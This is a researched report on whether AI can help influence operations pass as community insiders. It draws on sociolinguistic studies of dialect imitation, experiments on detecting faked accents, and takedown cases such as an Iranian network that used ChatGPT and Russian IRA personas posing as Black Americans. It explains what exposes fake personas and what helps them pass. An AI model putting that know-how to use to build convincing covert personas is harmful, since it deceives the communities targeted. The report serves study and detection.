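# Can AI help outsiders pass as members of a culture? Evidence on slang, references and music, and how to test for it

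## What it means to pass as an insider

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway public debate, and the ones relevant here hide or disguise who is behind them. Many use invented people who supposedly belong to the community the operators want to reach. This disguise has long been vulnerable because people who grow up in a community share habits of speech and knowledge that outsiders tend to get wrong, and a wrong word can give an outsider away. AI programs can now write, speak, sing and make video on request, which may remove that vulnerability.

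Two days after Catherine Connolly won Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, an X account whose owner claimed to be a young person from Belfast congratulated the "independent veteran MP". Connolly had sat in the Dáil, the lower house of the Irish parliament, whose members are called TDs (short for Teachta Dála), not MPs. O'Connor (2026) linked the account to a covert Iranian operation in *Irish unity, Palestine and Soleimani*, an analysis for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which tracks extremism and disinformation. O'Connor quotes the post in an Irish Times article, *Why are social media accounts linked to Iran, Russia and China posting about Ireland?* (2026).

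People in Belfast do say "MP", since Northern Ireland sends MPs to Westminster, but someone who posts every week about Irish unity would be unlikely to use it instead of "TD" for a politician in Dublin. "TD" is a shibboleth, a detail of language or knowledge that members get right without thinking and outsiders tend to get wrong. The term comes from the Hebrew Bible, where the Ephraimites gave themselves away by pronouncing the first consonant of "shibboleth" differently. A single slip is weak evidence, because a careless local could make it too. O'Connor writes that X's own location data, which placed the accounts in Iran or "Western Asia", helped expose them.

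Shibboleths are the testable part of in-group idiom, the slang, grammar, references, humour and musical style by which members of a community recognise one another. The young person from Belfast was a persona, an invented identity with a name, a biography and a manner of speaking that an operator uses to post. An outsider passes when members of a community accept them as one of their own. An insider judge is a member who decides whether a text, a song or a voice passes.

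Someone can pass as an insider in some settings without passing in all of them. For *Passing for a native speaker* (2002), the linguist Ingrid Piller interviewed people in cross-cultural marriages, and 27 of 73 second-language users of English and German claimed to pass for native speakers in some contexts. They described passing as a temporary performance, tied to a particular audience and medium. These are self-reports, so the count may be too high, but the description is relevant to influence operations because a persona on X only has to convince strangers who are scrolling, in writing, for a sentence or two.

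### Fluency, idiom, belief and persuasion

Saying that a program "writes like a native" can mean that its English is correct, that its phrasing is idiomatic, that readers take the writer for a member of the culture, or that the writing has the intended effect on them. Each of these can be true without the next.

The invented post "The authorities in Belfast should provide more affordable homes for young people" is in faultless English, but its writer could be from anywhere. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for African politics, where a grammatically plausible text may still fail to persuade in a particular political and cultural setting. The paper argues that the communities and registers represented in a program's training and testing matter more than whether it "supports" a language.

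Now suppose the post reads "That's our bins not lifted again, so it is." A reader from Belfast could find the idiom perfect and still think the writer is fake, because the account opened yesterday, its photograph hides the face behind a phone, and its other forty posts are about shipping in the Gulf. A persona can also pass by being bland, since plenty of people in Belfast post in standard English. An operator who worries that a wrong word will expose the persona may do best to avoid local colour altogether.

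Finally, suppose the persona calls for a boycott and a real neighbour answers "Aye, dead on." In Belfast, this literal expression of agreement often means the opposite. The neighbour has accepted the persona as a local worth mocking but is no more persuaded to join the boycott.

Much of the public evidence about such accounts comes from takedown reports, in which a platform, an AI company or a research group describes an influence operation that it found or removed. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025), a short example, covers the network behind the Belfast accounts. It describes who the operators probably were, how they worked, what text they generated and how far it spread. The operators wrote their requests to ChatGPT in Persian and got back fluent comments in English and Spanish, but typical posts drew 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or replies. These figures don't show whether the few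 people who saw the posts took the writers for Irish, because readers scroll past a dull post whether or not they believe it. No one has shown that a program wrote the "MP" post either, which appeared more than four months after OpenAI announced its ban.

Takedown reports are also inherently biased because they cover only operations that somebody caught. A persona that passed perfectly may never appear in one.

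### The layers of in-group idiom

An outsider can master one part of a community's idiom and fail at another. The table splits that idiom into six layers, with examples mostly from Belfast.

| Layer | Example | What usually exposes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "TD" for a member of the Dáil | One post |
| Grammar | The tag in "She can sing, so she can" | One post |
| Shared references | Which school, which street, which bus | A conversation with follow-up questions |
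| Humour and stance | "Aye, dead on" as disbelief | An exchange, seldom a single post |
| Timing | Slang that teenagers dropped two years ago | One post, if the reader is current |
| Sound and musical genre | A vowel, or the rhythm of a rap verse | A few seconds of audio |

The grammar example shows why a word list is not enough. The Belfast tag repeats the subject and auxiliary verb of the clause before it, as in "It's cold, so it is" and "She can sing, so she can". An outsider who has noticed only "so it is" might write "She can sing, so it is", which breaks a rule that locals follow without being able to state it.

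An outsider can also get every rule right and still sound wrong. A persona that puts "wee" before each noun and a tag after each sentence produces a caricature, an imitation that overuses a group's best-known features and misses the rest. One such post may pass as an insider's, but the caricature shows when the same account writes thirty in a row.

A post differs from a conversation largely in who picks the subject. The author of a post can leave out whatever might go wrong, but in a conversation the other person can ask about it, and in some places people have long practice at placing strangers. Finlay (1999), in *'Whatever You Say Say Nothing'*, describes "telling", the habit by which strangers in Northern Ireland work out from name, dress, manner and turns of speech whether the other is Catholic or Protestant. Finlay quotes Seamus Heaney's lines on the "manoeuvrings to find out name and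 school". The accounts Finlay draws on go back to the 1970s and earlier, and the habit may have weakened since. Still, it shows how many details of a Belfast persona have to agree. A first name like Niamh already suggests a background, and the answers about school and neighbourhood then have to fit it.

Stance is harder to define because it concerns what members feel no need to say. Several of the Iranian posts opened with "As an Irish person". Someone from Dublin might write that to an American, but among Irish readers it is redundant because ordinary idiom would already imply that the writer is Irish.

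Even members of a culture disagree about its jokes and memes. Nissenbaum and Shifman (2015) found that users of the message board 4chan treat knowledge of memes as a boundary between insiders and outsiders and argue constantly about their "correct" use. An outsider who gets a meme slightly wrong may therefore look like an insider with a different view of how to use it. A test of whether someone passes needs more than one insider judge, at least for jokes and memes.

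Researchers have measured the insider's advantage most directly in sound. *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents* (Goodman, Crema and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea in signalling theory that a mark of membership protects a group only if it is hard to fake. The researchers had speakers of seven accents from Britain and Ireland mimic one another's accents, picked the most convincing attempts, and mixed them with genuine recordings about two seconds long. Listeners labelled 62 per cent of the clips correctly.

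Goodman and Foley (2025), in a follow-up under the same title, repeated the test online with 2,033 people, most of them in the United States. The estimated chance of a right answer was 64 to 71 per cent for listeners judging their own accent and 50 to 57 per cent, little or no better than guessing, for people who spoke none of the seven accents. Listeners from Belfast, Dublin and Glasgow accounted for the difference; speakers of received pronunciation, the standard British accent, did no better than outsiders. Insiders therefore judge their own accent better than outsiders do, but the advantage varies between communities, and insiders still misjudge about a third of such clips. The mimics were amateurs who had two tries at each sentence.

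### Covert imitation and open borrowing

The discussion so far has been about covert imitation, in which the operator claims to be a member of the group. In open borrowing, the operator uses the group's style even though the audience can tell that the message comes from outside. There is a clear example of each from the Second World War.

In May 1941 British propagandists launched Gustav Siegfried Eins, a radio station that pretended to broadcast illegally from inside Germany. Its speaker, "Der Chef", posed as an old-school Prussian officer who was loyal to Germany and disgusted with Nazi officials. The British solved the problem of idiom by hiring a native speaker, Peter Seckelmann, a refugee from Berlin, to play him. The slip came when the writers ended the series with a staged Gestapo raid, and an engineer who knew no German broadcast Der Chef's death twice.

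Germany's propaganda ministry broadcast swing music to Britain by shortwave. Its band, Charlie and his Orchestra, would play an American hit faithfully for a verse or two, then switch to lyrics mocking Churchill. The band had to play well enough to keep people listening, but the singer didn't have to pass as an American.

The same research on Ireland found a present-day case of open borrowing. According to The Irish Times article, a Facebook page about Madagascar, apparently run by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, became "CGTN Gaeilge" in July 2025 and began posting in what looks like machine-translated Irish. The clumsy Irish may make readers laugh, but it doesn't reveal who is behind the page, because Facebook already labels it "China state controlled media". Iran's AI-generated Lego rap videos borrow a musical genre in a similar way.

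The distinction changes what counts as success. Failing a shibboleth can end a covert persona's operation. The same mistake only makes an open borrower a little less charming, and an obvious foreign accent may even be part of the joke. Neither description fits a real member who posts an outsider's draft, whether for money or out of conviction. Schroeder and colleagues call such mixed arrangements "cyborg" propaganda. The idiom and the identity can then both be genuine even though the message comes from an outsider.

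### What a model adds

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. The text includes forum threads, song lyrics and jokes as well as encyclopaedias, so the model picks up some in-group idiom, more of it from communities that write a lot online. A user can ask in one language for text in another, request a particular voice, and paste in a stranger's reply for the model to answer. Related models do similar things with speech, music and video.

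Outsiders had other ways to pass as insiders before AI, but each has limits. Even a good slang dictionary doesn't show how often people use a word or who may say it. Machine translation produces whole sentences, but usually in the standard language. Copied posts are perfectly idiomatic, but an outsider can't use them to answer questions, and a search may turn up the original. A hired native can do everything, as Seckelmann did, but must be paid, may reveal the deception, and can write only so much in a day.

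The question is therefore how much uplift a model provides, meaning how much better a person does a task with it than with other available tools. One way to measure uplift is to compare pass rates, the share of items that insider judges accept as coming from a fellow member. Suppose judges in Belfast accept 40 of 100 posts that outsiders wrote with a dictionary and a translation program, and 65 of 100 that similar outsiders wrote with a model. The uplift is 25 percentage points. If a hired native scores 90, the model has closed half the gap. An operator might still accept the model's lower pass rate in order to keep the work secret and produce a thousand posts a day.

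Schroeder and colleagues expect models and people to work together, with models supplying volume, translation and variations on a message, and people supplying local language skills, cultural knowledge and credibility. They base this partly on models' weaker performance in African languages, so the forecast is less well supported for a community as heavily documented as American teenagers.

Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI has used it for improvements between one version of a model and the next, which involves no human comparison.

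The harmful-task sense is used in dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists influence and manipulation among the risks from malicious use, alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how AI developers report chemical and biological evaluations of their models, describes a common design for measuring uplift in those fields. One group works with AI tools, and a control group works with ordinary internet access. It is getting harder to keep AI out of the control group, because search engines now build it into their results and participants can consult a chatbot after hours. Language tasks make this harder still, because modern translation services run on neural networks closely related to language models.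 Machine translation without such a model is partly a thing of the past, so a tester has to decide which year's tools the outsiders in the control group should have.

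## What sociolinguists have found about outsiders who imitate a community

To measure how much a model helps outsiders imitate a community, a tester needs to know how well they do it without one. Sociolinguists, who study how speech varies between social groups, have collected examples of this imitation for decades. Nearly all of their evidence concerns speech rather than writing, and most of the speakers were not trying to deceive anyone.

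### Four conditions for talking like a group

In *Acts of Identity* (1985), the linguists Robert Le Page and Andrée Tabouret-Keller proposed that people shape their speech to resemble the groups they want to identify with at the time. *Language and Social Identity*, a teaching page from Evergreen State College, lists the four conditions the linguists said people must meet to do this. They must be able to identify the group; have adequate access to it and be able to analyse how its members behave; have a strong motive to join, which the group's reactions then reinforce or reverse; and be able to change their own behaviour.

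A model would help outsiders most with the condition of access. An operator in Tehran can't spend five years listening to teenagers in Belfast, but a model's training text may include much of what such teenagers have posted in public. That text mostly lacks what members say only to each other, at home and in private chats. The model also does the analysis, so the operator can ask for a post in Belfast English without knowing any of its rules.

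Adults find it hard to change how they speak because they carry over habits from their first dialect. Text written by a model can avoid the operator's habits, but it will have the model's own, and an operator who doesn't know the dialect can't tell when the model gets it wrong.

Motivation is harder to apply to paid operators, because Le Page and Tabouret-Keller had in mind people who want to belong and who adjust when the group welcomes or rebuffs them. A salary is enough to motivate an operator to produce posts, but it doesn't provide the group's reactions. The operator can paste replies into a model and ask what went wrong, but only if somebody replies, and the typical posts in the Iranian network that OpenAI described got no replies.

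An operator can define the group to imitate too broadly, for example by asking for a post by "an Irish person" when the intended readers are young nationalists in Belfast. A model can explain how the communities in a city differ, but the operator still has to know that the differences matter.

### Words and sounds cross more easily than grammar

The best-known case of an outsider whose speech passed as a community member's is Carla, a thirteen-year-old white girl from a Black neighbourhood of Camden, New Jersey. Hatala described her in 1976, and the sociolinguist William Labov discussed her in 1980. According to Rickford's summary in *Ethnicity as a Sociolinguistic Boundary* (1985), Carla had taken up much of the local culture, including its dancing and verbal skills, and Black youths apparently accepted and liked her. Both Black and white listeners thought she sounded Black.

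Many Black Americans speak African American English (called Black English in older studies), a dialect with its own rules for verbs. For example, "he tall" is a normal way to say "he is tall". In her recordings, Carla used only some of the dialect's grammar, vocabulary and intonation, and she used forms of "be" and the -s of "she walks" in ways that the dialect's verb system generally lacks. In his summary, Rickford doesn't report how many people listened to her, so we can't calculate a pass rate. But her case does show that listeners can accept a speaker even when a linguist would find her grammar wrong for the dialect.

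Rickford found a similar split on an island off South Carolina with about a hundred residents. He recorded Mr King, who was white, and Mrs Queen, who was Black. Both were over eighty and had lived there nearly all their lives. Their pronunciation was so close that a West Indian who overheard Mr King's tape wondered whether he was West Indian too. But Mrs Queen left 76 per cent of her plural nouns without an ending, as in "two brudda", and Mr King only 6 per cent. Most of her passives had the creole form without "be" ("Dis house build since I married"), and none of his did. Mr King wasn't trying to imitate anyone, so his speech shows what a person can pick up from neighbours over a lifetime without trying. The two had gone to segregated schools, which Rickford thinks limited their exposure to the subtler parts of each other's grammar.

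Vocabulary seems to be the easiest part of a dialect for outsiders to pick up. Rickford reports that Ash and Myhill (1983) compared white speakers in Philadelphia by how much contact they had with Black speakers. Those with more contact knew more of 24 vocabulary items and used some of the sounds, but their grammar hadn't changed. The comparison is weak because it included only one white speaker with little contact. Research on people learning a second dialect of their own language found a similar pattern. In *Dialect Acquisition* (1992), J. K. Chambers followed six young Canadians who had moved to southern England and found that they picked up local words faster than local pronunciations.

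Rickford's tentative explanation is that words stand on their own, while a grammatical feature depends on the rest of the grammar. Someone can swap "truck" for "lorry" without changing anything else, but to drop "is" correctly, they have to know where the dialect allows it.

The order doesn't always hold, however. Black Philadelphians who had a lot of contact with white people moved towards white speech most in their grammar. In a study by Walt Wolfram that Rickford cites, Puerto Ricans with many Black friends adopted virtually every feature of African American English. Rickford concludes that contact matters more than the structure of the language. Age matters too. Virtually all white people who moved to Philadelphia before they were eight shared certain local speech features with those born there.

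### Right features, wrong rates

Part of a dialect is how often its speakers use each feature. Speakers of African American English drop "is" only some of the time, and how often they do depends on the surrounding words. Members of the community learn these rates unconsciously.

In *The linguistic consequences of being a lame* (1973), Labov measured how much the rates of dialect features vary even inside one community. "Lame" was Harlem slang for a boy who didn't hang out with a street group. Labov's team recorded members of the Thunderbirds, a group of boys aged 9 to 13, and four lames from the same apartment building. At first hearing, all of them seemed to speak the same dialect, and the differences appeared only in the counts.

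| Feature | Thunderbirds | Lames |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping "is" where it could shrink to "'s" | 52% | 12% |
| Double negatives such as "Nobody knows nothing" | 98% | 76% |
| "It's a policeman at the door" for "There's a policeman" | 79% | 9% |
| Dropping the last consonant of "past" in "past me" | 94% | 93% |
| Dropping the last consonant of "passed" in "passed me" | 74% | 19% |

The last two rows show that the lames dropped the consonant in "past me" as often as the Thunderbirds did, but mostly kept it when it marked the past tense. An imitator who knows only that the dialect "drops final consonants" would not know about this distinction. The numbers come from very few boys. The lames were also isolated locals, not outsiders, so the gap could well be larger for a real outsider.

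One lame, Lesley, also made an outright mistake with the nickname of the Thunderbirds' leader, Boot. The boys usually pronounced it without its last consonant, and Lesley, trying to restore the missing sound, called him "Book". Someone who regularly spent time with Boot would have known the right consonant. Labov classes the mistake as hypercorrection, in which a speaker applies a correction where it doesn't belong.

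Guy and Cutler (2011), in *Speech style and authenticity*, looked for the opposite error, overuse, in white teenagers who were involved in hip-hop and shifted towards African American English. The study examined the same final consonants as Labov's. Guy had earlier proposed that the rates at which these consonants survive in different kinds of word are powers of one another. If the final consonant survives in 80 per cent of words like "missed", where it marks the past tense, it should survive in about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of words like "mist", where it doesn't. A speaker who deliberately shifts style disturbs this relation, so the distortion is a sign of performance.

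The psycholinguist Julie Sedivy describes the results in *Rachel Dolezal & the Science of "Sounding Black"* (2015), an article for Nautilus. Guy and Cutler compared nine teenagers with five rappers. Several teenagers dropped the consonants often and exaggerated the difference between the two kinds of word. Chuck D, a Black rapper from a middle-class home on Long Island, did the same. Eminem, who is white, had a pattern similar to that of the Black rappers Dr. Dre and Nas. Used to detect outsiders, the method would therefore have flagged Chuck D and cleared Eminem, because it detects effort, which insiders sometimes make too.

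### Borrowers and accepted outsiders

The white Australian rapper Iggy Azalea uses African American English in her songs but not in her other public speech. In *'First things first, I'm the realest'* (2015), Eberhardt and Freeman counted how often she leaves out "is" and "are" in her lyrics and found extremely high rates compared with other rappers, which amounts to caricature. They argue that this exaggerated style made her success possible, and that her success rests on appropriating Black language and culture, a charge that critics also bring against AI-made rap. Anyone can hear her Australian accent in interviews, so she is borrowing the dialect openly, and an unusual rate doesn't expose her as an outsider.

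People often borrow another group's speech without hiding that they are outsiders. Ben Rampton's *Crossing* (1995) gave the name "crossing" to the use of a language or style that belongs to an ethnic group other than the speaker's own. Rampton studied teenagers in a multiracial English town, where white and Black teenagers used bits of Panjabi, white and Asian teenagers used Caribbean Creole, and many put on an exaggerated Indian English. The study shows that members may tolerate or enjoy an outsider's use of their way of speaking, but it is little evidence of whether a stranger would pass, because the teenagers' friends already knew who they were.

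Sometimes a style comes to mark a different group from the one it started in. Many young people in British cities say "ting" for "thing". According to *Maybe it's a grime ting*, this pronunciation can signal a street identity that young people adopt especially through grime, a British relative of rap. The right insider to judge a grime lyric might therefore be someone from the grime scene, whatever their ethnic background.

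A few outsiders gain lasting acceptance. *Unexpected but authentic use of an ethnically–marked dialect* (Sweetland, 2002) describes a 23-year-old white woman who consistently used many features of African American English and counted as a member of the group. She grew up in a Black neighbourhood of Cincinnati, and her Black friends called her "basically black", as Sedivy reports in Nautilus. She tended to avoid slang and the features the media stereotype most, such as dropping "is" and "are". Sonya Fix found the same restraint in white women with close ties to a Black community. These women may have been showing that they knew the limits of their membership.

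None of these cases involved deception. The Cincinnati woman's friends could see that she was white and knew where she had grown up, and they accepted her partly because of that history. An operator has to invent a persona's history, and readers can judge the persona only by its posts.

### Who catches a faked accent

There are no figures on Carla's listeners, but there are many from the 2024 experiment on faked British and Irish accents, which Goodman and Foley ran with three colleagues. The volunteers read sentences chosen to bring out the sounds that separate the seven accents, and they mimicked speakers of their own sex. More than a month later, 55 volunteers each judged twelve clips in their own accent, six genuine and six faked.

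In a second phase, 934 people from the UK and Ireland took part in an online version. Those who spoke one of the seven accents did the same task. Everyone else heard fourteen clips, one genuine and one faked for each accent. First-phase volunteers answered correctly 68.6 per cent of the time (424 of 618 responses), and second-phase volunteers did so 61.6 per cent of the time (7,189 of 11,672).

The table gives a 95 per cent interval for the chance of a correct answer for each accent, estimated from Goodman and Foley's combined data. The listener counts combine both phases and may include a few people who gave no answers.

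| Accent | Native listeners | Natives' accuracy | Other listeners' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfast | 33 | 68–83% | 59–76% |
| Glasgow | 49 | 66–85% | 48–71% |
| North-east England | 40 | 66–84% | 52–73% |
| Dublin | 19 | 62–80% | 46–68% |
| Received pronunciation | 194 | 51–67% | 42–64% |
| Bristol | 13 | 50–75% | 48–70% |
| Essex | 33 | 50–70% | 52–73% |

Natives did clearly better than other listeners for Glasgow, north-east England and Dublin. Belfast natives scored high, but outsiders also did fairly well on the Belfast clips, and the interval for the difference just includes zero. The 2025 follow-up by Goodman and Foley still lists Belfast among the accents for which the original study found a native advantage. The study had only thirteen Bristol listeners, so it was very unlikely to detect a native advantage there even if one exists.

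The researchers attribute the regional pattern to conflict. They draw on Timur Kuran's idea of ethnification, in which an ordinary habit becomes a sign of group membership. In Kuran's example, from the last years of British rule in India, homespun hats became "Gandhi caps" that marked the wearer as Hindu, while Muslims turned to fur hats. On this view, centuries of tension, especially with the south-east of England, made people in Belfast, Glasgow, Dublin and the north-east listen closely for impostors. Many Essex speakers, by contrast, moved there from London within the last 25 years.

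The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't measure tension, and a rough check of whether a region's ethnic diversity predicts its score was inconclusive. The clips themselves may account for part of the pattern. Everyone in Britain hears received pronunciation on radio and television, so mimics may fake it better, and outsiders did little better than guess on those clips. The follow-up argues against this kind of explanation by pointing out that speakers of received pronunciation did no better than Americans. But those speakers heard only clips of their own accent, while the Americans heard all seven accents, so the comparison can't show whether the speakers were bad at spotting fakes or the fakes were good.

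Familiarity may also explain why insiders are better at detecting imitation. In *A Neural Marker for Social Bias Toward In-group Accents*, a brain-imaging study, Scottish listeners identified their own accent better than a southern English one, while English listeners who had been living in Scotland for several months identified both equally well. Identifying an accent is easier than detecting a fake one, but the result suggests that some of the insiders' skill comes from exposure and that outsiders can acquire it.

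The length of the sample probably matters a lot. Goodman and Foley cite then-unpublished work by Hoskin and Foulkes on the language tests that some countries give asylum seekers. Syrians judged whether a speaker was Syrian with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy. Other Arabic speakers, and linguists who weren't Syrian, correctly rejected about 85 to 88 per cent of false claims. Those tests use more speech than a two-second clip, but their speakers may also be easier to catch for other reasons.

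### Is authenticity in the speech or in the audience?

Whether Carla counts as a speaker of African American English depends on the definition. Labov's 1980 definition gives priority to central grammatical features, and by that standard she doesn't speak it. Guy and Cutler take a similar approach, looking for authenticity in the statistics of consonants. This approach is attractive because counts don't depend on a listener's mood or prejudices and can reveal patterns that no listener notices.

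However, a count needs a norm, and somebody has to choose whose speech sets it. Labov chose the core members of street groups because they were the most consistent speakers, which suited his purpose of describing the dialect. A detector built on that norm would reject the lames, who were outside those groups but belonged to Harlem as much as the Thunderbirds did.

Mary Bucholtz, Nikolas Coupland and Penelope Eckert treat authenticity as something people confer on one another. Bucholtz (2003) prefers the term "authentication", the social process by which someone comes to count as genuine. Eckert (2003) calls the authentic speaker an ideological construct that linguists helped build by deciding whose speech was worth recording. Coupland studied Welsh radio presenters who perform a broad version of their own dialect for listeners who are in on the joke. Sweetland similarly argues that linguists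 should consider how a community itself decides who belongs.

One problem with this view is that audiences disagree. Campbell-Kibler (2009) played listeners pairs of short recordings that differed in whether the speaker said "-ing" or "-in'". When one speaker said "-ing", some listeners thought the speaker sounded intelligent, while others heard someone annoying who was trying to impress. Listeners' own backgrounds also matter. In a study by Cheng and Cho (2021), 105 listeners rated the voices of Korean Americans speaking English, and Korean listeners were more likely to hear the speakers as Korean.

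A test of imitation needs different data depending on whether authenticity is a property of speech or something audiences grant. In the first case, the tester gathers a large sample of members' posts, counts features in it, and measures how far the imitations depart from those counts. In the second, the tester shows the imitations to insider judges and records how many pass, mixing in posts by real members to see how often the judges reject those too. Carla would do well on the second kind of test but badly on the first.

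The pass rate is the better measure of whether an influence operation's persona will fool readers, because they judge posts without counting consonants. Consonant counts are more useful to an investigator who has six months of an account's posts and wants to know whether a local wrote them. The counts could expose an imitation that fools readers.

### Predictions for later evidence

The human cases suggest four predictions about imitation with or without a model.

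1. Imitators copy vocabulary before grammar. People learn a dialect through contact, and words are the easiest part to pick up. A model might reverse the order, because its training text is full of a community's grammar but can't contain slang that appeared after the training ended. If insiders accept a model's grammar and laugh at its slang, the human pattern doesn't carry over.

2. Frequency gives imitators away more than outright errors do. Labov's lames and Guy and Cutler's teenagers used real features of the dialect at unusual rates. But the lames sounded normal at first hearing, so the effect should be weak in a single post and grow as a judge reads more from the same account. If judges who read thirty posts do no better than judges who read one, the prediction fails for readers, though it may still hold for software that counts.

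3. Judges with more at stake detect better. The accent experiment fits this idea but can't establish it, because the communities differed in much besides their history of conflict. A better test would vary the stakes within one community, for example by paying some judges for each impostor they catch and penalising them for each neighbour they accuse.

4. Restrained imitations pass more often than colourful ones. The white women in Fix's and Sweetland's studies used many features of African American English but tended to avoid the most stereotyped. If the same message passes more often with six dialect features than with two, restraint isn't what makes an imitation convincing.

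## Takedown reports on fake insiders written by people

Carla and most of the other outsiders sociolinguists recorded had spent years among the people they came to sound like. The staff of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts from St Petersburg, had to learn to sound American from a distance. They did their best-known work between 2014 and 2018, before anyone could ask a chatbot for a post in a particular dialect, so their results are a baseline for judging what AI adds.

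### How an office in St Petersburg studied Americans

The agency, usually called the IRA, began work in 2013 with money from the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. In 2019 the US Senate Intelligence Committee published a volume on the agency's methods, based partly on indictments and press interviews with former staff. By July 2016 the American department had more than 80 employees. One former employee said that staff had to study tens of thousands of comments to learn how Americans wrote and argued online. Applicants to the better-paid Facebook department took a test of English and American politics. Two employees toured the United States in 2014 to gather intelligence. Managers handed out lists of American holidays and set shifts to match American time zones.

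All this provided some of the access and analysis that Le Page and Tabouret-Keller thought an imitator needs. The managers also banned the American department from promoting Russia or Vladimir Putin, because they believed that Americans don't normally talk about Russia.

Most posts had no political message. A former employee described writing about cakes and favourite music and occasionally adding a political post. The Facebook page "Army of Jesus" posted short devotional lines for days, then falsely announced on 1 November 2016 that Hillary Clinton had approved removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance. The next day it posted another devotional line, "Never hold on anything tighter than you holding unto God!" That line is ungrammatical, but the page had over 216,000 followers when Facebook removed it.

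### Posing as Black Americans

The IRA invented Texans, Muslims, veterans and feminists, but it put the most effort into targeting Black Americans. *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency* (DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues, 2018) analysed data that the platforms had given the Senate committee. It found one or two Facebook pages or Instagram accounts aimed at each of the other ethnic and religious groups, and dozens aimed at Black Americans. The accounts aimed at Black Americans also shared and promoted the work of genuine Black media, which means that much of what their followers read came from insiders.

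Some of the personas drew large audiences. "Luisa Haynes", supposedly a young Black activist, gained more than 50,000 Twitter followers in just over a year, and more than two dozen news outlets featured her posts, according to the National Urban League's *Race, Lies, and Social Media*. The Facebook page "Blacktivist" had about 360,000 likes, more than the Black Lives Matter movement's own page.

*Black trolls matter* (Freelon, Bossetta and colleagues, 2022) tested whether these were exceptions. The researchers sorted the accounts behind 5.2 million of the IRA's original tweets by the identity each account claimed. Earlier studies had grouped Black activist personas with other left-wing ones. Freelon and colleagues separated them and found that 107 of the 218 "left" accounts presented themselves as Black.

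Of the tweets from those 107 accounts, 75.1 per cent got at least one like, 73.1 per cent at least one retweet and 42.9 per cent at least one reply. The shares for every other type of persona were much lower. The Black personas still led on all three measures after the researchers controlled for followers, images and other features of the tweets. Conservative personas got slightly more reactions in total, 25.0 million against 22.7 million for the Black personas, but from nearly four times as many accounts and almost three times as many tweets. The other left-wing personas got 4.6 million.

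The IRA's own accounts supplied less than 1 per cent of the retweets and replies that the Black personas received, so the IRA didn't manufacture this response by retweeting itself. But Freelon and colleagues warn that their data don't show who the other people were. Freelon and Lokot's earlier study, *Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum* (2020), found that most people who replied to IRA accounts shared the politics those accounts professed. People can share a persona's politics without belonging to the community it claims, so these replies can't stand in for the verdicts of insider judges. People may also like a post for its content, such as a video of police violence, regardless of who posted it.

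Activists who dealt with the personas directly give better evidence of how insiders judged them. In April 2016 Blacktivist tried to organise a rally in Baltimore on the anniversary of the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man who had died after his arrest there. Heber Brown, a Baltimore pastor and organiser, privately messaged the account to ask whether its operator was a local activist. According to the news site Baltimore Fishbowl, the operator answered "Me personally – no", claimed to have volunteers in the city, and apologised when Brown objected.

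Blacktivist failed to pass as a Baltimore activist, but Brown didn't conclude that the operator was foreign. He thought it was someone else trying to profit from Black people's pain. His fellow organiser Jamye Wooten told the newspaper AFRO that they had suspected undercover police.

Other activists noticed something odd but found an innocent explanation. For BuzzFeed News' *These Americans Were Tricked Into Working For Russia* (2017), reporters spoke to Micah White, a co-founder of Occupy Wall Street, who had given a telephone interview to a "Yan Big Davis" from the IRA-linked site BlackMattersUS. White noticed the strange accent and assumed that Davis was African. Davis later emailed about a group of jailed Black radicals who "were in rows of the first people who fought with police brutality". White ignored the request for help, partly because the interview had been so strange, but never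 thought that Davis might be Russian.

Omowale Adewale, who taught self-defence classes in New York for another IRA front, also thought the voice on the phone was African. Adewale was wary until the first monthly payment of $320 arrived, and grew suspicious again when the group had trouble paying and never wanted to discuss politics. For both men, the accent suggested that the caller hadn't grown up in Black America, but it didn't expose the operation, because many Black people in the United States grew up elsewhere.

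The IRA also hired people to appear on camera. The Daily Beast's *Russia Recruited YouTubers to Bash ‘Racist B*tch’ Hillary Clinton Over Rap Beats* describes "Williams and Kalvin", two Black video bloggers who claimed to live in Atlanta and attacked Clinton over rap beats. In one video they said that "the Muslim" was funding her campaign. ThinkProgress reported on a later video in which a man who appeared to be Williams confessed that he had never been to America. The presenters' appearance fit the identity they claimed, but Talking Points Memo's *Russia Agitprop, Not Sending Their Best Edition* judged that the show didn't seem like something a person living in the United States would make.

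Fake insiders who are fluent in English can also arouse suspicion. In a case study published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), a reporter connected the largest Black Lives Matter page on Facebook, which was fake, to a white man in Australia, who denied any involvement. Several activists had already told the reporter that they were suspicious of the page.

### What the IRA's grammar gave away

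Boyd, Spangher and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing the Internet Research Agency’s Social Media Operations*, looked for traces that a reader might miss by comparing 969 of the IRA's English-language Twitter accounts with 1,078 other English-language accounts from the same period. To reduce the influence of subject matter, they converted the tweets to short sequences of parts of speech, such as a pronoun followed by an adverb. They then trained a program to separate the two sets of accounts over many rounds, removing distinguishing features after each one.

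If both sets came from the same population, the program should soon have done no better than guessing. This happened when the researchers tried to separate random groups of ordinary accounts. But the program could still pick out the IRA's accounts after every round. A further comparison, which the researchers call preliminary, suggests some of the reasons.

| Share of an account's text | IRA accounts | Other accounts |
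|---|---|---|
| Interjections, including emoji | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| "I", "me" and similar words | 3.0% | 6.3% |
| "We", "us" and similar words | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Internet slang and abbreviations | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Swear words | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Words of more than six letters | 19.1% | 13.4% |

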